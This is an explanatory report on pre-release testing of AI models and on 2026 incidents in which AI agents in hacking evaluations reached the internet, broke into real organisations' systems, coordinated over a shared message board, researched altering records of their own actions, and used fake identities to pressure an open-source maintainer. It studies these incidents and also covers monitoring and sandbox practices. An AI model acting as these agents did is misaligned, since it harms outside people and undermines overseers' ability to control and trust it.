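*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts OpenAI made before release with what its models later did in ChatGPT. OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. It then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and made the same count in real conversations after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

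OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares simulating deployment with the company's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. When the real rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The usual tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The simulation's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

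Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system. For 9 of the 20 categories, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model gave a better estimate than the researchers' prediction, largely because many rates barely changed between the two models.

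The study also measured how easily a model can recognise a test, an ability that limited Apollo Research's findings on Astra. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from a test or from real use. It answered "test" for at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests and for about 5% of the real conversations.

Rates of misbehaviour often varied more over the time a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation.

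The main comparison also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and anything sent through the API, so it would have excluded the bank's assistant. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison with the same data because the conversations are private. When the OpenAI team used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

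### Can a test cover every context?

A developer might object that no test before release could include every context, because nobody can list them all. Even five possible values for each of the six conditions in the first table would give 15,625 combinations (5⁶), and each would need many conversations. Feffer and colleagues agree that it is impossible to understand a model's entire risk surface.

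But this doesn't excuse every omission. OpenAI had already discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, and long conversations were foreseeable. Testers can also sample real conversations without listing contexts first, as Williams and colleagues did. A company with a new product has no such conversations yet, but it can simulate customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose developers could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls before real customers encountered them. However, any tool that could make changes was a mock-up, so the simulation couldn't show whether a real refund would go through correctly.

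Developers rely on staged release, monitoring and incident reports for contexts that nobody anticipates. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests. The company recommends starting with limited access, monitoring what the model does and being able to pause it or go back to an earlier version. The company also turned failures seen in use into new tests, and found that models that did better on these tests behaved more safely afterwards.

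A small first stage can miss a rare problem. If an assistant seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 users has only about an 18% chance of including anyone it harms. Larger samples can still miss rarer failures. A sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had held one conversation a week, that failure would have happened about 50 times a week.

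Monitoring also depends on someone recognising the harm. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed a clinical system through four and a half months of live use and judged each answer by whether clinicians accepted it. Acceptance shows whether clinicians found an answer useful, but they may accept a wrong answer, just as ChatGPT's users approved of flattery. People who never use the system can't rate it at all, even when it harms them, as it would if the bank's assistant persuaded a customer to empty the account she shares with her husband.

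Even effective monitoring detects a failure only after it has affected someone. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days, but it couldn't undo any decisions users had made on the flattering version's advice.

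## What happened when the test environment was not itself tested?

A model can also harm people before anyone releases it. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real companies and people during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment built by Irregular, the security lab that also tested GPT-6 Astra. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agents reached the internet through flaws in the software around the test or through connections that people had provided, on purpose or by mistake. They then relied on exposed credentials, weak security or deception.

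All three organisations were running capability evaluations, which measure the most a model can do, so they had switched off some of the safeguards used in customers' versions. Protecting outsiders then depended largely on the test environment, and each organisation had made a wrong assumption about its own.

### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to its own copy of Artifactory, a product that fetched packages for them.

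In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI explains that the service was meant partly as a precaution, to reduce the agents' direct contact with the internet. But the service had internet access, and many of the agents shared one credential for using it. An agent that took over the service could therefore reach the internet without a connection of its own.

OpenAI's report describes more than two months of warnings. The May events took place while OpenAI was training models, and the later ones during evaluations.

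| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed | The report mentions no response |
| 12–13 May | Several began leaving one another messages on the service | The report mentions no response |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet access |
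| 27 June | Some scanned the research network, which set off an alert | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail | Responders found that agents had gained an administrator's control, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | – | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Some reached the internet through the rebuilt service | OpenAI didn't detect it |
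| 11–13 July | Agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI didn't detect it |
| 19 July | Others attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, which set off an alert | Responders began stopping ExploitGym |

One team at OpenAI had seen the messages in May, and in June the responders worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July, or understand why communication between agents mattered. Capita had a similar problem when its business units didn't share their test results.

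The early July repairs addressed the problems responders had just found by removing the shared credential from new work, blocking the vulnerable routes and restricting what agents could ask the service to do. The agents then found a separate, previously unknown flaw and reached the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming. A scan for known flaws would have found none in the rebuilt service. An assumed-breach test would have been more useful, because testers could have started with full control of the service, which agents had just gained, and seen what they could reach from it.

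In its report, OpenAI warns other companies that agents can combine several flaws, logins and access rights into "attack paths that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". OpenAI's own environment contained such a path. The sandbox blocked direct connections and the service fetched packages, both as intended, but an agent in the sandbox could reach the internet through the service. OpenAI has since removed the service from this research environment. It also plans to test supporting services and the configuration around them, rather than relying only on tests of individual systems.

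Before late May, this may have been a scoping failure. A test of the package service would plausibly have found a way out, since the agents found several, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its earlier security testing to show whether anyone had looked. After OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet, the main failure was the company's response. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

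The tasks had a flaw too. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations, and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent can succeed at an impossible task only by cheating, so the impossible tasks pushed agents towards the part of the environment that OpenAI hadn't secured.

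About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, did the review with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not realise that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, when it traced the alert about its own infrastructure and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

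### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review records of its own tests. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

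All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection until the July review.

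The most serious incident involved four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that matched a real website's address. When Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

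Either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Anthropic says both could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, monitored the runs as they happened, and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April.

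Sampling was unlikely to catch so few bad runs. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs. Checking whether the machines could reach the internet would have been far less work, and more reliable, than searching the transcripts for the consequences.

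In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security programme that took priority over other work, including research, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Among other changes, it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". While it was securing its own clusters, its models were running hacking exercises in another company's environment.

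This case comes closest of the three to a clear scoping failure. The spring programme did not cover the outside environment, a simple connection test would very probably have found the problem, and by Anthropic's account neither company had run one. Anthropic is the main source for all three points.

In its July review, Anthropic searched the transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, but it missed a set of runs that also had access. It found them in August while preparing material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, including training and non-cyber evaluations. Software selected 9.2 million for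 Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, for two good reasons. It wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and the agents needed to download tools. Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", but expressed a reservation about monitoring.

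UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%.

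In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but warns that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI hadn't told the agents to stay off outside systems or to avoid deceiving people because, it says, such instructions hadn't previously seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

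AISI allowed internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The risk grew because the agents became better at using the connection, so the judgement could have gone out of date even if nobody had changed the network.

An ordinary penetration test of AISI's sandbox would probably not have prevented the incident, because the agents never broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. Testers looking for ways to break out would have found the sandbox secure, and would have had no reason to report an internet connection that AISI had approved. They would have found the danger only by asking what a capable agent might do to other people through that connection.

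AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It later searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

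### Four questions about each environment

The guarantee that no outsider would come to harm rested on a different assumption in each test.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people assume? | Agents could use the package service without reaching the internet freely | The environment had no internet access | Agents would use the internet only to get tools |
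| Who owned the part in question? | OpenAI, which hosted the service | Irregular, though Anthropic wrote the instructions | AISI |
| Who checked the assumption? | Responders, but mainly for routes that agents had already used | Neither company | AISI, but for earlier and weaker models |
| Who noticed the failure? | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | AISI's general security monitoring |

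Unclear ownership explains only the second case, in which Anthropic and Irregular each controlled part of the test and either could have believed that the other had closed the connection. OpenAI and AISI controlled their own environments and could have changed them without asking anyone.

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had grouped together incidents with different causes. He also mentioned Meta, which had accidentally connected a test to the internet. In his view, "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". This fits Anthropic and AISI better than OpenAI, whose monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning and actions during the evaluations, but it also didn't act on evidence it had.

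### Were the models mainly at fault?

The open connections would have done no harm if the agents had left outside systems alone, so perhaps the models were mainly at fault. Anthropic moved toward this view over six weeks. On 30 July it considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment is the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that Claude had been told it had no internet access and had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as simulated. When AISI disclosed its incident on 4 August, Anthropic's response again stressed how to evaluate agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

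By 31 August Anthropic was blaming both the environment and the models, citing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

On 9 September Anthropic said its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because they relied on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had since replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5's behaviour changed little, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw only individual results from the run were also much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run.

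The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run, which Anthropic presented in July as an encouraging sign, but it carried on in most of the replays.

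*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October study, gives the most detailed evidence about Mythos 5. The researchers returned to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. Long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would cause harm.

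After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking was harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A test that only asked the model about its intentions would have been misleadingly reassuring, much as a chat test can overstate how often a model refuses when acting as an agent.

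Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Attempts that reached this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
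| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

All eight models were tested in the same environment, so the environment can't explain why their rates differed so much. The original AISI runs also suggest that behavior depended on the model, since the five models other than Mythos 5 and Sol took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. But a low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model respects limits. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back in the simulated exercises, they mainly cited practical obstacles, so they might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier. Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, and Astra stated in 89% of its attempts that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement in Anthropic's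 newer models would carry over to a situation that didn't look like a test.

METR's review supports the view that OpenAI's agents were also at fault. Many of them joined the attack on Hugging Face although they recognised that it was out of scope for their tasks. Some also researched how to alter the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had reached the answer.

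The METR review's scope was too narrow to show how the models' share of the blame compares with OpenAI's. OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. The review also didn't cover how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information. They report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their evidence on what the models did and why is therefore much stronger than any they could offer on why OpenAI's staff didn't stop them.

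Anthropic has given METR wider terms for a review of its four incidents, including access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. Anthropic employees may also share confidential information with the reviewers.

Other evidence suggests that the test conditions strongly affected the models' conduct. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym when given the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges for Astra, described earlier, a more explicit written scope alone had a similar effect.

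The models' conduct was a serious fault, and Anthropic was right to revise its first account, but that conduct doesn't excuse the failure to test the environments. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave this badly, whereas anyone with access to the test machines could have checked for an internet connection in advance. Developers also run capability evaluations because they don't yet know what a new model can do, so it makes little sense for the safety of the test to depend on the model behaving well. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which studies the model's faults, reaches the same conclusion, insisting that test environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

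How the models behave matters more when nobody can isolate the environment. The bank's assistant has to send requests to live accounts to be useful, so its designers can limit those requests but can't disconnect it from the accounts.

### Anthropic's practices for outside testers

On 31 August Anthropic published practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and asked them all to commit to these practices. The practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents. Anthropic also follows them internally. They don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, such as Fable 5.

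| Practice | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Run tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked the connection |
| Have the model under test look for ways out of the sandbox before the evaluation begins | OpenAI's agents found flaws in the package service during the evaluations |
| Confirm that each task has a solution | Models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and some of AISI's instructions were wrong |
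| State in the instructions which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope | AISI set no limits on how agents could use the internet, and Anthropic's instructions didn't limit where Claude could search |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if it leaves the scope | Anthropic found its incidents months later, and AISI after three days |

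A sandbox should normally allow outside connections only to the model itself. Testers would then have to install in advance any software the agents need, and couldn't offer a shared service like OpenAI's. This rule would also have prevented a problem at both OpenAI and AISI, where agents in separate runs found one another's messages and used what the others had left behind.

The second practice is to test the environment by having the model attack it. The model first reads the sandbox's configuration to look for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length before an evaluation, because a flaw that an agent finds once in a thousand attempts will probably turn up in an evaluation with several thousand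 runs. A failure to escape is weaker evidence about the sandbox than a success, especially if the model suspects a test and holds back, or if the next model is more capable.

Testers may find it hard to confirm that every task has a solution. METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw is exploitable, and ExploitGym included impossible tasks by accident. A tester could at least leave out tasks that no person or model has solved, although the hardest tasks reveal the most about a very capable model.

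The fourth practice also changes how the instructions are worded. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording describes the environment and may be false. It was false in Irregular's tests, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The new wording would still have prohibited access. Mythos 5 made three attacks despite the words "DO NOT ATTACK", which shows that an instruction can't replace a closed connection. However, AISI had put those words in a summary of past work, not in the instructions themselves.

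Monitoring also depends on the information the monitor is given. Anthropic tested several monitors on its incidents, and one that looked for sabotage and extreme recklessness in the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour. The practices require testers to give the monitor the exercise's written scope, so that it can check the model's actions against the permitted targets instead of relying on the model's account of where it is.

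OpenAI's response to its June alert shows that a monitor is of little use if staff allow the run to continue. Anthropic's practices require the monitor to alert a person and end the exercise when a run leaves its scope. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for severe alerts. Its staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June run, since the responders had already confirmed that the agents were using the package service in ways OpenAI hadn't intended.

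Sealing the environment makes some tests less realistic, because a human attacker has internet access. Anthropic allows exceptions, but for an unreleased model it will first work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time and is building controls that let agents reach some addresses and not others. A bank that hired a firm to test its assistant with AI agents would face the same choice on a smaller scale. Before the test, it would need to check whether its staging copy could reach the live payment system, even if the bank and the firm were both sure it couldn't.

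## How can exclusions be tested or covered?

The bank could easily forget to check its staging copy if nobody wrote down that the test relied on the copy being separate. Listing such assumptions in writing is the easiest remedy for exclusions. Other remedies are to give testers a head start, have someone else check the scope, or bring outsiders into the company.

### A register of exclusions

An exclude list lists what testers should leave alone. A register of exclusions would also record the reason for each exclusion, the assumption that makes it seem safe, who tests the excluded part instead, and when they last tested it. Such a register is a proposal, not an established standard, though the payment card standard already requires companies to justify what they exclude and to test its separation from what is in scope.

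Suppose again that the bank's AI team tests the model, the application and the documents, while its security team tests the tools, the servers and the firmware. Nine pairs of components fall between the two scopes. In December 2026 the bank might fill in its register for them like this:

| Pairs | Reason for the exclusion | Assumption the bank relies on | Who will test it | Last tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
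| Model–tools, application–tools | The AI team may not touch accounts | The tools open only the logged-in customer's record | Both teams together, on the staging copy | Never |
| Documents–tools | A firewall blocks direct connections | Text in a document can't lead to a request for another customer's record | Both teams, in the same exercise | Never |
| Application–servers, documents–servers | The AI team lacks server skills | An intruder on a server can't read the assistant's credential or alter documents | The security team, starting with control of one server | March 2026 |
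| Model–servers | Neither team knows inference servers well | The inference server accepts commands only from the application | An outside firm | Never |
| Model–firmware | A test could ruin a graphics card | Error correction and the IOMMU keep bit flips from altering the model | Nobody | Never |
| Application–firmware, documents–firmware | An attacker would normally have to go through the servers | Tests of the servers and firmware would find that route | Nobody | Never |

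The register assigns six of the nine pairs to a tester, and the other three all involve firmware. Including the six pairs that teams already cover within their own scopes, 12 of the 15 now have a tester. A named manager should sign for the remaining three, so that someone has at least decided to leave them untested. An assigned pair has not necessarily been tested, however, and when the bank writes this register, only two of the nine pairs have ever been tested.

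The last column matters because results go out of date. If the bank replaced the application in June, the March test covered a system that no longer exists. An entry should therefore expire after a fixed period, or sooner if the bank changes the model, a credential or a tool description. The bank would also need entries for things that aren't components, such as conversations in two languages or the staging copy's connection to the payment system.

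Nobody has measured whether such a register prevents incidents, but the incidents of summer 2026 suggest where one might have helped. The entry for OpenAI's package service would have had to name who had checked that agents couldn't use it to reach the internet, and an empty cell might have prompted someone to test it. AISI's entry for internet access would have shown that the risk judgement was made before the models being tested existed. But a register, like an exclude list, can contain only what somebody has thought of, so it would not have included the web shell that CISA's team found. Recording a warning also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, as Capita's case shows.

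Anthropic's August 2026 risk report offers a partial precedent in AI because it includes a section on considerations outside the scope of its argument about misalignment. A similar list of untested parts in a system card could help its readers.

The bank could write its nine entries in an afternoon, but a system with 30 components would have 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2). A sensible register would list only the pairs that exchange data or commands, or in which control of one component gives an attacker control of the other. The register would also help an intruder decide where to attack, so the bank should protect it as carefully as its test results.

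### Assumed breaches and joint exercises

A test that starts from outside may never reach the later steps of an attack. Suppose testers have to get past the model, the application and the tools in turn, with a 30% chance of beating each one in the time available. They would reach the tools in only 9% of tests (0.3 × 0.3) and learn nothing about the tools from the other 91%. If the organisers gave them control of the application's requests, the testers would reach the tools every time.

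CISA's team at the federal agency could not get beyond the Solaris servers until a separate phishing attack led it to Windows passwords. In an assumed-breach test, the team could have been given such a password on the first day.

Managers may dismiss a serious finding because the testers "started inside". The bank can answer this objection by choosing starting points its threat model supports, such as one stolen employee account. It also has to track any real credentials it hands out and cancel them afterwards.

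In a joint exercise, people from different teams follow one attack together. At the bank, an AI tester could plant an altered document, and a security tester could follow the resulting request through the application to the tools. This exercise would cover all three pairs in the register's first two rows. Majumdar and colleagues also want people from outside the technical teams to take part, including policy experts and specialists in the field where the system will operate.

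Security teams call a different kind of joint exercise "purple teaming". The attackers show a technique, the defenders check whether they detected it, and the two groups fix the problem together. *AI Security Priorities* argues that this yields richer findings than separate exercises because defenders can adapt immediately. This claim is based on the judgement of experienced practitioners, not on measurements.

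Defenders who take part in an exercise know an attack is coming, so the bank wouldn't learn whether they would notice a real one. CISA avoided this problem at the federal agency by attacking covertly before working with the defenders. The bank could do the same on a smaller scale, with two weeks of covert testing and one week of joint work. The joint week would take staff from several departments away from their usual jobs.

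### Testing layer by layer

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* turns its four areas into phases that testers work through in order, starting with the model and ending with how the whole system behaves as it runs and interacts with people and other software. If a team following this plan forgets the servers, a whole phase will be empty.

The plan doesn't prevent every omission. A team could finish the infrastructure phase without examining the firmware. Testers may also produce four separate lists of findings and never connect them, a problem that AI-Infra-Guard shares. They can reduce this risk by starting each phase with the attacks that worked in the previous one. The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly has testers adapt successful prompts to the whole system. A bank with 30 days for testing should reserve some of them for the last phase before testing begins.

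NIST's ARIA pilot offers some support for using several kinds of tests, but it didn't evaluate the OWASP guide, which is a collection of expert advice.

CSET suggests that a developer could closely restrict what a model can do, instead of listing everything it must not do, and have the red team test those limits. The bank might let its assistant use five tools, open only the current customer's record and refund at most £50. Testers can try to break each limit and know when they have tried them all, which they could never do with a list of forbidden topics. But the assistant would become less useful, since a customer disputing a £60 payment would have to wait for a member of staff.

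### When an authority checks the scope

All of these remedies let the company under test decide what to leave out. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, takes away part of that decision. Financial authorities choose which firms must carry out "threat-led" penetration tests, normally at least every three years. The testers use current intelligence to imitate groups likely to attack that firm, and they attack the live systems behind critical or important functions, such as payments.

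The firm proposes the scope, but the authority must approve it. If the scope includes a supplier, the firm must ensure that the supplier takes part. If the test might harm the supplier's other customers, the supplier can arrange one pooled test for several financial firms. Detailed EU rules adopted in 2025 require at least 12 weeks of active attack and a purple-team exercise near the end. They also let the organisers give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", which amounts to an assumed breach.

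This addresses several of the usual reasons for an exclusion. Managers can't quietly protect a weak component if an outside authority insists on testing it, and a supplier will find it harder to refuse. But the scope starts from the firm's functions, not from a list of components. The bank might count payments as critical and its support assistant as a convenience. It could then propose a test that omits the assistant, even though the refund tool connects the assistant to the payment system. The authority would object only if it knew about that tool, which it would learn from the register.

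A 12-week attack on live systems is expensive and somewhat risky, which helps explain why the law doesn't require every firm to undergo one. The results go to the authorities, so outsiders can't easily tell how often these tests find flaws that narrower tests missed.

DORA applies to the bank. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is for the company that makes the model. Signing it helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure.

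Under the code's chapter on safety and security, developers agree that qualified, independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, will evaluate these models. They can skip the outside evaluation if, for example, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Developers also agree to state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop, and to check their defences through measures such as red teaming.

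The security measures in the code mainly concern the theft of a model's weights, so they do little to protect the bank's account records. The developer could follow the code and the bank could pass its DORA test without either of them examining what the model does with the bank's tools. The bank could close this gap by proposing a DORA scope that includes the assistant and its supplier.

### Outsiders inside AI companies

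Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs. An outsider who can only send prompts cannot check these procedures.

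Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October 2026 that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff have company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain narrow categories, such as customers' data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

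OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for agreeing the scope, settling disputes and publishing results. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

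Two of the assessors have described their terms. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for models' attempts to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls during training, evaluations and use inside the company (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of alignment after training (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Neither description includes an attack on servers or firmware. These assessors can see much more than the testers of GPT-6 Astra could, but they still work within an agreed scope. Apollo Research secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, so readers should be able to learn what it couldn't examine.

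### What has closer access revealed?

The clearest results come from two short tests of companies' internal defences. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own agents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring. Both tests found new vulnerabilities, which is a good result for three and six person-weeks of work. However, the March test covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring and security, and it didn't prevent the company's incidents that year.

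METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report are harder to interpret. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They tended to agree, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

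The three reviewers began this October review under terms that predated METR's new access, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Because the review appeared five days after Anthropic's announcement, it can be mistaken for a product of the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. The review shows that an unredacted document alone can change an outsider's mind, though not what people learn from working inside the company.

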